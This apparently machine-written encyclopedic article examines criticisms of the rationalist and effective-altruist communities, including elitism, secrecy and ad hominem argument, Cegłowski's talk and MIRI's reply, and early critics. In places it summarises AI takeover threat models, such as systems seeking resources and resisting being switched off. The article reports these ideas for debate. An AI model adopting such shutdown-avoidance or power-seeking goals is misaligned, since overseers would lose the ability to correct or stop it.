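# Criticisms of the rationalist and effective-altruist communities: elitism, secrecy and style of argument

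## The two communities and the charges against them

The rationalist community grew out of the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and knowledge of cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. The two communities share many members and produced much of the early work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Critics accuse them of elitism, treating rationality as a credential, secrecy, and arguing in a style that hides weak premises. People from both communities now work at the leading AI companies and fund much of the research on AI safety, so the accusations often come up in disputes about whether AI is dangerous at all.

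### The rationalists

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog about errors of reasoning. Its main contributors were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who never went to college and had been publishing essays about superhuman AI since 1996. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces a genre of internet writing back to the blog's comments. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

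Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, the Sequences, became the founding texts. They describe the ways in which people fool themselves, and they recommend Bayes' theorem as the standard for changing one's mind:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the probability they should give it afterward. Suppose a person thinks a hypothesis is 10 percent likely and then sees something that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds move from 1:9 to 4:9, which makes the new probability about 31 percent. People rarely do this calculation, but the habit of holding beliefs in degrees spread, and they often express those degrees as numbers.

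A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a story Yudkowsky serialised from 2010 to 2015. Also in 2013, much of the community's attention moved to Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

The oldest organisation, which predates the blogs, is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky led its founding in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, remembers a time when enthusiasts thought Yudkowsky might be the only person smart enough to solve the problem of "Friendly AI", a superhuman machine that remains beneficial to humanity. As Yudkowsky worked on the problem, it looked harder, and he increasingly wondered whether human reasoning was good enough to solve it. In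 Goertzel's account, much of the writing on rationality came from the wish to make people better able to think about that problem.

In 2012 the institute spun off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches habits of thought at workshops. CFAR had held about 60 workshops by early 2020. In 2016 it announced that it would focus on people working to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

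### The effective altruists

Effective altruism started with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) describes the idea as treating ethics like a maths problem and finding out which causes save the most lives per dollar. The movement took its name from the Centre for Effective Altruism, set up in 2011 as an umbrella body for Giving What We Can and the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours.

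Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, began in the United States as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. AI is one of more than a dozen causes it funds, along with malaria, farm animals and housing. For 2026, it set aside $175 million for charities that GiveWell recommends.

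Coefficient Giving chooses causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. Lead poisoning did well on all counts. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of what went to either tuberculosis or malaria. Bangladesh had already cut blood lead levels by about 30 percent after acting against contaminated turmeric. Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning to AI safety. It argues that companies benefit immediately from faster AI, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people, so competition leaves safety underfunded. It began funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

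Some effective altruists focus on AI because of longtermism instead, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill introduced the word to the movement in 2017, according to Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. If ten billion people could live after us, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves ten thousand lives in expectation, and longtermists usually think that far more than ten billion could.

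### Where they overlap and where the borders lie

LessWrong was once a main way people discovered effective altruism. In a 2014 survey, 31 percent of effective altruists had first heard of the movement there, but by 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2 percent. Only 21.7 percent of respondents to a 2016 LessWrong survey (664 of 3,060) called themselves effective altruists. The two communities also have different aims. A rationalist may want only to see the world accurately or to get better at reaching private goals, while an effective altruist has committed to helping others impartially. Someone can keep the 10 percent pledge for life without knowing anything about Bayesian reasoning.

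Neither movement has a membership list, and people near the edge call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent". In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, Scott Alexander wrote that rationalists do not think they have achieved perfect rationality and keep asking to be called "aspiring rationalists", a phrase too long to catch on. Some effective altruists would like more distance from the rationalists, and Good Ventures has stopped funding projects connected with them.

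Critics disagree about the borders of these communities and draw them to suit what they want to criticise. The blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, puts effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation", because he considers shared ideas and methods more important than membership. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres draw the borders more widely with the acronym TESCREAL, which groups seven ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, as one lineage. RadicalxChange's *Why I Was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* draws them more narrowly. Its author still dislikes most rationalist writing, but withdraws an earlier conflation of rationalism with Silicon Valley and, to a lesser extent, with effective altruism. The essay distinguishes the rationalists,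 who have blogs, meet-ups and workshops, from the technology industry, which has companies and investors.

### How both came to work on AI safety

Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that LessWrong was the place to take artificial general intelligence seriously in the 2010s, before the mainstream did. Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group while at the payments company Stripe. Paul Christiano, another LessWrong contributor, helped devise the technique of training AI models on human preferences and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MIRI hired young mathematicians, and its staff traded ideas with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose director, Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Technology founders such as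 Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype provided funding.

Effective altruists were willing to choose jobs by their expected effect. Forlini reports that many went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could greatly benefit humanity but might also destroy it. Some critics now see these ties as a problem. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies.

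### The argument about AI

Machines far more intelligent than humans are very likely possible, and self-improving programs are a plausible way to get them. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Nearly every final goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different goals would have reason to seek both (the instrumental convergence thesis). Unless its makers take extreme care to match its values to human ones, such a system may destroy humanity as a by-product of pursuing something else. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, compares this to what humans did to the woolly mammoth.

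The worry is older than either community. Wilks (2019) traces it to a warning by Alan Turing in 1951 and to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. People who accept the argument differ widely in how sure they are. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology argument map of Bostrom's book, gives his central thesis as catastrophe being "a plausible default outcome". Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 percent. Nate Soares of MIRI, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR's Martin Kaste (2025) that time is running out.

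### The charges

Elitism can mean three different things, and a movement could be guilty of one without the others. The first is a belief that a gifted few should decide. Goertzel found an elitist strain in Bostrom and Yudkowsky and objected to the conclusion that it might be best for a small elite group to build advanced AI in secret. Journalists more often mean that the communities draw their members from a privileged few. Effective altruists are about 69 percent male and 75 percent white, and highly educated, which Forlini says makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist. The third meaning is that the communities leave decisions to a few people, whether or not those people are privileged or thought to be gifted. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes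 a "tech elite" with enormous power to shape the conversation about AI, part of it inspired by effective altruism and longtermism.

Rationality fetishism is the charge that the communities treat trained or self-declared rationality as a better credential than expertise or results. Sympathetic critics have made this charge, including Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who later led Open Philanthropy. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, says the Sequences implicitly promise that people who learn this art of thinking can solve all their problems and join the small elite that shapes the future. The article calls that promise untrue. Cultural critics see a similar faith well beyond LessWrong. *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, describes a common belief in Silicon Valley that intelligent people with the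 right mental tools can save the world.

Secrecy means withholding research, decisions, affiliations or complaints from people with a fair claim to know them. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI through a network of political committees, philanthropies and research groups. Former insiders also allege secrecy, usually about events inside an organisation. The communities usually justify withholding something by calling it an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus.

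Critics of the communities' style of argument say it makes weak premises hard to see. Rao, who has friends among the rationalists, thinks they are good at expressing doubt within a model but poor at doubting the model itself. Someone can lower their confidence from 80 to 60 percent and look modest without asking what counts as value or who is entitled to set the priorities. AI researchers make a narrower version of this complaint. Goertzel says that arguments that show only that a disaster is possible are passed off in conversation as showing that it is likely.

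Many critics combine these charges or add others. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls strongly disagreeing when a colleague called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019. Torres changed position within months and now calls the movement a dangerous cult, citing first Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor behind the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Talking Points Memo finds the communities' ideas absurd, at least in their popular form, but adds that this does not make AI safe. Trump administration officials also attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026.

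Several very different kinds of evidence bear on these charges. Texts by leading members and their critics show what those people argued, but not how many others agree. Surveys can show who belongs and what members complain about, but only for those who respond. Tests of reasoning and forecasting can compare members with outsiders on questions that have known answers. Academics have done fieldwork in the communities and traced their co-authorships, grants and intellectual origins. The evidence on secrecy consists almost entirely of published policies, internal documents and insiders' testimony, which readers have to take partly on trust. Case reports of abuse, fraud and violence can establish that something happened and who knew of it, but not how common such cases are. The public debate in the press and in Washington mainly shows how people use the charges.

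## Telling a criticism of an argument from an attack on the people who make it

Most of the charges against the rationalists and effective altruists concern their backgrounds, motives and associates, which are a separate subject from whether AI could destroy humanity. People on both sides of the dispute move from one subject to the other. They are sometimes right to do so, because a fact about a speaker can be a good reason to trust a claim less, though it is almost never a good reason to think the claim false.

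### Attacks on the speaker

An *ad hominem* ("to the person") argument criticises an argument by criticising whoever made it. The philosopher Douglas Walton sorts these arguments into five kinds in *Ad Hominem Arguments*, while *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) lists the three that logic textbooks usually teach. The labels overlap, but the forms below cover most of the ad hominem arguments people make about AI safety. The examples are invented.

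| Form | What the attacker does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | Points to a fault of character or intellect | "Yudkowsky never went to college, so his argument can't be any good." |
| Circumstantial | Points to a motive or bias | "AI companies only talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful." |
| Tu quoque ("you too") | Points out that the critic does the same thing | "You say AI is dangerous, but you work for Anthropic." |
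| Guilt by association | Passes one person's faults on to another | "Bankman-Fried cared about AI safety, and look at him." |
| Genetic fallacy | Rejects a claim because of where it came from | "People got this idea from science fiction." |

Attacking the person who makes an argument is not always a mistake. Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) discusses a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child replies that the advice is worthless because the parent smokes too. This is a mistake, because smoking damages lungs no matter who says so. But if the child is only asking whether the parent is sincere, the question is fair, and the parent can reply that nicotine is addictive. An Anthropic employee who warns that AI may kill everyone is in a similar position. The job is a good reason to ask how seriously the employee takes the warning. The employee may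 answer that careful people should build AI before careless people do, but whether AI is dangerous does not depend on whether that answer is good.

Sometimes the alleged inconsistency is not real. Walton discusses an old example in which a hunter accused of barbarity asks why his critic eats harmless cattle. The logician Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that the comparison holds only if the critic "turns butcher for amusement".

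Walton tests an attack on someone's character by asking whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the attacker concludes that the claim is wrong or only that the speaker's word should carry less weight. Timing also matters. Scientific American describes "poisoning the well", which means attacking a person before the audience has had a chance to judge. Its example is reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist before they see his film.

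### Straw men and weak men

A critic attacks a straw man by arguing against a distorted version of a view instead of the view itself. For example, the argument about AI is that a machine could destroy humanity as a by-product of pursuing something else, so replying that computers cannot hate us attacks a straw man.

A critic can also mislead people without distorting anything. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) takes up the work of the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, who distinguish misrepresenting an opponent's argument from picking a weak opponent and treating that person as the whole opposition. The weak opponent is usually called a "weak man", and *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) points out that the critic's description of a weak man may be scrupulously accurate. There is also a "hollow man", an argument that the critic attributes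 to nobody in particular and that perhaps nobody has made.

Scott Alexander explained in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) why it works so well to attack "weak men", the real but unrepresentative members of a group. His example is an atheist who attacks religion by citing the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals. The church exists and does what the atheist says. But people who keep hearing about it start to think of it as typical, and once they have watched someone defeat a terrible argument for religion, they are less open to a good one. Ordinary believers then feel they have to defend people they cannot stand. Alexander also saw the opposite problem. If the church has broken someone's windows, that person is entitled to complain, and saying that most religious people are not like that does not answer the complaint.

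Whether Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud supports a criticism of effective altruism depends on what the critic wants to prove. The fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and it is weak evidence about the honesty of the typical effective altruist, who did not take part in it or steal anything else. It is much better evidence of how carefully the movement's leaders looked into a man whose money they accepted.

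### When facts about a speaker matter

They matter most when the speaker's word is the evidence. Suppose that someone gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true. A witness then asserts it. This witness would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 percent

Now suppose it turns out that the witness gains from the claim and would have asserted it with probability 0.8 even if it were false. The calculation becomes

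0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11 percent

Discrediting the witness has removed nearly all the support the testimony gave, but it has not refuted the claim, which is now about as likely as it was before the testimony. To lower that probability below 10 percent, the critic would have to show that the witness is *more* likely to say such things when they are false, which is true of few people.

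The same arithmetic applies to a crowd. A second, independent witness who is as reliable as the first one initially seemed would raise the probability of the claim from 25 to 50 percent. If the first witness turns out to be biased, the second still raises it from 11 to about 27 percent. But a second witness who only repeats the first adds nothing. It is therefore fair to point out that a hundred people who worry about AI because they read the same essays should not be counted as a hundred independent witnesses.

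Character and motive also matter when someone asks for money or power, such as a grant, a new law or control of a very capable machine, because they are asking others to trust decisions that nobody can inspect yet. Goertzel's objection to letting a small elite group build advanced AI in secret is about this kind of trust. It would still hold even if every argument that AI is dangerous were sound, because people can be right about the danger and still be unfit to control the technology.

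Finally, some claims are about the speakers. If a community says that its members reason unusually well, their mistakes are evidence against that claim. A blogger published a long post arguing that Yudkowsky is often confidently and badly wrong, and Yudkowsky objected to how the post made its case. *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* replied that opening an essay on animal consciousness with an attack on Yudkowsky would be bad form, but that this post was about Yudkowsky, so the charge of poisoning the well did not apply. It did not take the blogger's side in general, and called the post a failed attempt to lower Yudkowsky's status.

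### When the argument is open to inspection

In his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky explains when to stop caring who is speaking. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should believe the geologist. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a small advantage.

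He explains why with a lawn sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works like the night. The truth of a claim gives rise to arguments for it, and the arguments convince the experts, so a person who already has the argument learns nothing more from the experts' agreement:

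P(claim | argument, expert) = P(claim | argument)

He admits that this is never quite true in practice. An expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and it may take thirty years of experience to judge whether a step in an argument is any good. He named global warming as a subject on which people should not try to judge the evidence themselves, because he thought there was so much of it that someone checking it alone would do even worse than someone choosing which authority to trust.

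One reader of the essay objected that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to judge it, and that what they present is often a small part of what convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, thought that audiences overrate their ability to follow an argument, and that this is why popular cranks can beat experts in a debate.

Both objections apply when the subject is AI. Anyone can consider whether a very intelligent machine would have to be kind, but hardly anyone can check how Yudkowsky gets from there to a 99.5 percent chance of catastrophe. A reader who adopts his number is relying on his testimony, so it is fair to examine his record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* does this. It claims, for example, that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a fast "take-off", a sudden jump to superhuman AI, because the arguments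 for it still had large gaps. After commenters offered a more charitable reading of another example, the author said that example needed more caveats or should be removed.

### Cegłowski's talk

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk in Zagreb, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski sorted his objections to superintelligence into arguments against the idea and arguments about the people who believe it. He asked the audience to imagine strangers in robes who say that a UFO is coming. The "inside view" means hearing them out and weighing what they say, while the "outside view" means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison. Cegłowski thought that superintelligence failed on both views. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk a decade later, in June 2026.

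Cegłowski starts with a fair summary of Bostrom's case. Minds exist, they are made of ordinary matter, and human minds are only a few of the possible ones. Computers can still get much faster, a machine mind would work at computer speed, and it would want to improve itself. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) praised the summary but corrected the last point, since Bostrom says only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent machine would want it. MIRI then answered 22 arguments, 11 of each kind.

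Several of the technical arguments are about how much intelligence can achieve. Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, and that a program on a server has no body either. His other example was the Australian soldiers with machine guns who failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. MIRI replied that a program with an internet connection can trade shares, send email and hire somebody to catch the cat, and that people are easier to persuade than cats. Since then, programs have proved able to do a lot without a body. In 2026 AI agents write and run software, communicate with people and break into computer systems. Cegłowski is still right that being clever does not guarantee getting one's way. He also said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because ability belongs to a civilisation and not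 to one mind. MIRI answered that copies of a program could work together like villages of Einsteins. Large teams of AI agents now do work together, but they still need factories and power stations that people run.

His arguments against AI self-improvement have held up less well. He said that AI was succeeding because researchers poured data into fairly simple neural networks, which left no part for a program to keep improving. He also thought that a young AI might need decades of company and care, like a very slow child. MIRI replied that a program can patch itself and restart, and that it can learn from far more experience than a person can. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years sees about 100,000, and MIRI estimated that Britain's National Health Service sees that many in 3.6 hours.

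Cegłowski was right about the data and the neural networks, which still underlie the best systems. But nobody had to raise those systems like children for decades, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. So AI does help to improve AI, though people still take part and no program has rewritten itself into a superintelligence in a few days. MIRI's view that such a loop might double a system's abilities in weeks remains a forecast.

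The evidence on motives is mixed. Cegłowski expected complex minds to have complex aims, and recalled a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI replied that corporations are complex but may simply aim to make money, and that complicated goals need not be humane. Today's models do not look like machines with a single fixed goal, which favours Cegłowski. But there is little demand for a model as idle as the roommate, and companies train models to keep working at a task for hours.

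He also complained that nobody can define "general intelligence". MIRI answered that a vague word does no harm unless its meaning shifts partway through an argument. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity like processor speed, and current models support that doubt because they are very good at some things and poor at others. But the case for danger depends only on AI having the abilities that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

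His technical point that has lasted best is "Slavic pessimism", the argument that because people cannot build a secure webcam, they are unlikely to program ethics correctly into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. MIRI agreed, and said that researchers should aim for machines with limited tasks and designs that tolerate mistakes. The argument is grounds for distrusting any plan to make such a machine safe, but it gives no reason to think the machine would be harmless.

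The other 11 arguments are mostly about what the belief does to believers. Cegłowski calls it "Religion 2.0", with a God, a Devil, eternal life, great urgency and a need for money. He says it makes rich men think they are Batman, and that enthusiasts give each other more credit the wilder their ideas are. He also says believers start to behave like the scheming machine they fear, and his main example is Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time. Cegłowski says he had seen rationalists call people they thought ineffective "Non Player Characters", a term for background figures in video games.

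MIRI distrusted this approach because it works equally well against true and false ideas. A clown who says 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says it is 5. The agronomist Norman Borlaug would have sounded like a megalomaniac if he had predicted he would save a billion lives. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and one has to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart.

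This is right as a defence of the thesis. By the witness calculation, resemblance to a religion can at most remove the trust that believers' testimony had earned. But Cegłowski also said that people who reason their way to preposterous conclusions, and feel sure of them, should not be running a culture. That objection is about who should have power rather than whether the thesis is true, so temperament is relevant to it. MIRI replied that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the chain reaction. That is true, but his temperament might still matter in deciding whether to give him control of the bomb.

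Two of the points he listed under the outside view are really criticisms of the reasoning. One is that multiplying astronomical numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. MIRI did not answer that; it defended only the idea that our time might be pivotal. The other is that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fascinating but impossible to test. MIRI called the difficulty of testing "a huge problem" and said it tried to make its ideas precise enough for others to find the errors. This criticism is weaker now that researchers can run experiments on capable AI systems, though nobody can yet run one on a superintelligence.

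The two sides' underlying disagreement is about what to do with a persuasive argument that nobody can test. Cegłowski takes his answer from Scott Alexander, who was once convinced by one crackpot history after another, until he noticed that they contradicted each other and decided he was too easily persuaded. MIRI thinks that when a failed experiment could kill everyone, there is little choice but to rely on argument. It listed five of its beliefs, such as that a machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent, and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski.

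### Replies that evade criticism

Other replies are less open. An easy way to avoid a criticism is to call the critic hostile, which is an ad hominem about motive and has the same limits as any other. A hostile critic is more likely to bring a charge even if it is false, but in the example above this only lowers the probability that the charge is true from 25 percent to 11. A critic who hates effective altruism should still win the argument if they have documents that support the charge.

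"Doing EA Better" (2023), written anonymously by about ten effective altruists, describes a politer way of attacking the person instead of the argument. It says that members who question the movement's foundations get a reputation for "poor epistemics", meaning bad habits of reasoning, or for not being "value-aligned". It also says that some critics have learned to play dumb and ask questions instead of stating objections. Much of this rests on the writers' own experience, which is harder to weigh because they are anonymous, although they say they had careers and funding to protect.

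Effective altruists can also agree with the critic, a move the physicist Michael Nielsen calls "EA judo" in his notes on the movement. If someone says that malaria nets are a poor use of money and that economic growth would do more good, the effective altruist replies that this is a claim about how to do the most good, which is the question effective altruism tries to answer. That makes the critic a participant in the project. Nielsen thinks at least half of the outside criticism he hears is of this kind, and he counts the ability to absorb it among the movement's most attractive features. The reply is fair when the criticism really is about whether nets or growth would do more good.

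Asking a critic for evidence and a better alternative stops being fair when the critic doubts that the movement's institutions can make such judgements well. The same institutions will assess the answer, so whoever asks is assuming the point in dispute. Nielsen quotes a Twitter exchange in which one person says that some effective altruists make themselves miserable by trying to give away everything, and another replies that this is the fault of those people, not effective altruism. He compares this to communists and libertarians who explain that each failed experiment was not the real thing. If the failures continue, he argues, something is wrong with the principle, because being workable is part of being a good principle.

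"Doing EA Better" distinguishes shallow critiques from deep ones. A shallow critique might propose rating some charity 12 percent higher. A deep one suggests that a basic method is wrong, criticises prominent people, is political, or sounds like an outsider wrote it. The writers say the movement loves shallow critiques and resists deep ones, and they call its decisions opaque. Their best example is an entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, which warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry, submitted under a pseudonym, won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

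Scott Alexander had already argued nearly the reverse in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, which he wrote during the contest. He thought that effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism far too much. A careful post by one of the movement's leaders might get 25 to 50 votes on its forum, while an attack on its approach to development aid got 389. He compared effective altruists to his fellow psychiatrists, who will cheerfully confess that their whole field is racist but get angry if asked why they prescribe one form of ketamine and not a cheaper one. The question about ketamine is harder to accept because it implies that a particular doctor is failing particular patients, while the charge of racism is aimed at nobody in particular. His example of specific criticism within effective altruism is a review arguing that Open Philanthropy had kept funding criminal justice reform after it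 should have seen that its other programmes did more good. Readers could not have guessed the review's conclusion in advance, identifiable people stood to lose by it, and it was clear what to do in response.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they divide criticism differently. "Doing EA Better" counts an attack on a powerful person as deep, while Alexander would count it as specific. On either account, the warning about Bankman-Fried would be unwelcome. They differ over criticism that is broad and names nobody. Alexander's vote counts are good evidence that effective altruists like to read such criticism, but poor evidence that anyone acts on it.

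The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the contest in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He was glad that it existed but expected it to reward criticism that left the movement's basic assumptions alone. He recalls in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* that when he first made the point briefly on Twitter, people asked him to say exactly what was wrong, which is partly why the essay grew so long. The essay won a lesser prize. Mowshowitz later wrote that in a sense this proved his point, though he doubted that the essay had changed any minds. But he could also have claimed to be proved right if it had won nothing, so the prize is not evidence for his charge. It would be more useful to know whether criticism changes what organisations do. Alexander's favourite example does not help much with that question, because Open Philanthropy had already ended its criminal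 justice programme when the review came out.

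## Early critics on elitism and claims to superior rationality

MIRI is a better place to look for the effects of criticism. Between 2007 and 2015, several critics said that people at the institute, which was called the Singularity Institute for most of that period, wrote and spoke in an elitist way, or showed a confidence in their own rationality that none of their achievements seemed to justify. Its director publicly conceded much of this. One critic later came to share the institute's worry about AI, and another withdrew part of the complaint.

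### Carrico on "technocratic elitism"

In 2007 Dale Carrico, who has a doctorate in rhetoric, accused transhumanists of a "self-appointed technocratic elitism" that devalues democratic debate. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits, and Yudkowsky moved in their circle. Carrico reasoned that people who see progress as an accumulation of inventions that will bring abundance whatever anyone decides have little reason to consult those who must live with the inventions. He expected money to flow to the movement and strengthen its reactionary wing, because the rich and powerful like to hear that ordinary people know too little to have a say.

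Carrico's evidence came from a journalist's report on a transhumanist conference in Chicago. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had said there that ordinary citizens would not know what to do with eternal life, because "the masses don't have any clear-cut goals or purpose". The remark is plainly elitist, but it is poor evidence about anyone except Minsky. A co-founder of a group campaigning for longer lives called it crabby and elitist, and challenged anyone to find another transhumanist who agreed with it. The report quoted Yudkowsky as saying only that somebody should create a friendly superintelligence before somebody else created a malevolent one. Carrico took this to mean that Yudkowsky wanted to be in charge, which may have been true but was not in the quotation.

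A reader using the name "Utilitarian" summarised Carrico's critique in ten points and answered each of them. The reader agreed that talk of literal immortality was nonsense, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, and that some AI developers had for years been badly wrong about how soon they would succeed. The reader thought Carrico valued democracy for its own sake and did not fully share that view, which gives the charge of elitism some support. But the reader rejected the comparison with religion, arguing that similar things could be said about environmentalism or socialism, so it was still necessary to examine the substance.

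Carrico refused to discuss when superintelligence might arrive until its advocates knew what "intelligent" meant, and he put the chance of anyone building one close to zero. His position looks weaker now that companies have deliberately built very capable AI without settling the definition. He also called Yudkowsky the would-be guru of a "Robot Cult", and one of his allies filled the discussion with quotations about narcissism, none of which has anything to do with AI or democracy.

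Carrico's political forecast was more accurate. Rich men, among them Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of what followed. But it is hard to say that their money made the communities reactionary. Critics now complain that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies, as Carrico might have predicted, and that they are organising support for a government-mandated slowdown, which he did not foresee.

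### A complaint about publicity

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, was a friendlier criticism. The student wanted people to take existential risk more seriously and complained that Yudkowsky was putting them off. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, his colleague Michael Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety". He had added that another colleague would watch for a second Eliezer Yudkowsky, because he then knew of nobody else who could take over the project.

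The student thought people would hear this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost anyone else's. Even if the claim were true, they could not check it, and people distrust anyone who seems to be grabbing at status. They would then think less of everything else he stood for, including reducing existential risk. The student had seen this happen among clever acquaintances, and concluded that Yudkowsky's remarks had made a catastrophe more likely. The student argued that donors should withhold money until the institute promised to be more careful. Carl Shulman, who wrote about the same risks, thought the institute did the cause more good than harm.

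Vassar's answer, as the student understood it, was that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of use. This account is second-hand, and the student invited Vassar to correct it if it was wrong. If Vassar did say this, it is a good example of treating rationality as a credential, because doubting the institute would itself disqualify a person from having an opinion worth hearing.

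Some commenters thought the post too mild. One said that a recent row, which had driven a well-known member off the site, would make any newcomer suspect "some loony cult thing". Another was reassured that as soon as one person criticised the institute, others joined in. Two commenters applied published cult checklists and came to opposite conclusions. Somebody looked up Yudkowsky's pay for 2008, which was $88,610 in a town where the median income was about $69,000, a comfortable salary but less than gurus usually make.

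The most useful exchange was about relying on one man. A commenter pointed out that in other fields nobody expects a particular person to solve an open problem. The reply was that such reliance was neither normal nor good, that it happened because there was no field yet, and that it should be less of a problem in ten years. That prediction was correct, as Longterm Wiki describes AI safety as a well-funded field with hundreds of researchers.

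In 2014 the student added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying that the post rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute and no longer applied to it. The student wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed. The point about publicity still holds, because it depends only on the meteorite remark and some knowledge of how people react to boasting. The student had also guessed, based on a poll of LessWrong's readers, that the site's founders had traits of Asperger's syndrome, but the complaint did not depend on this.

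### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

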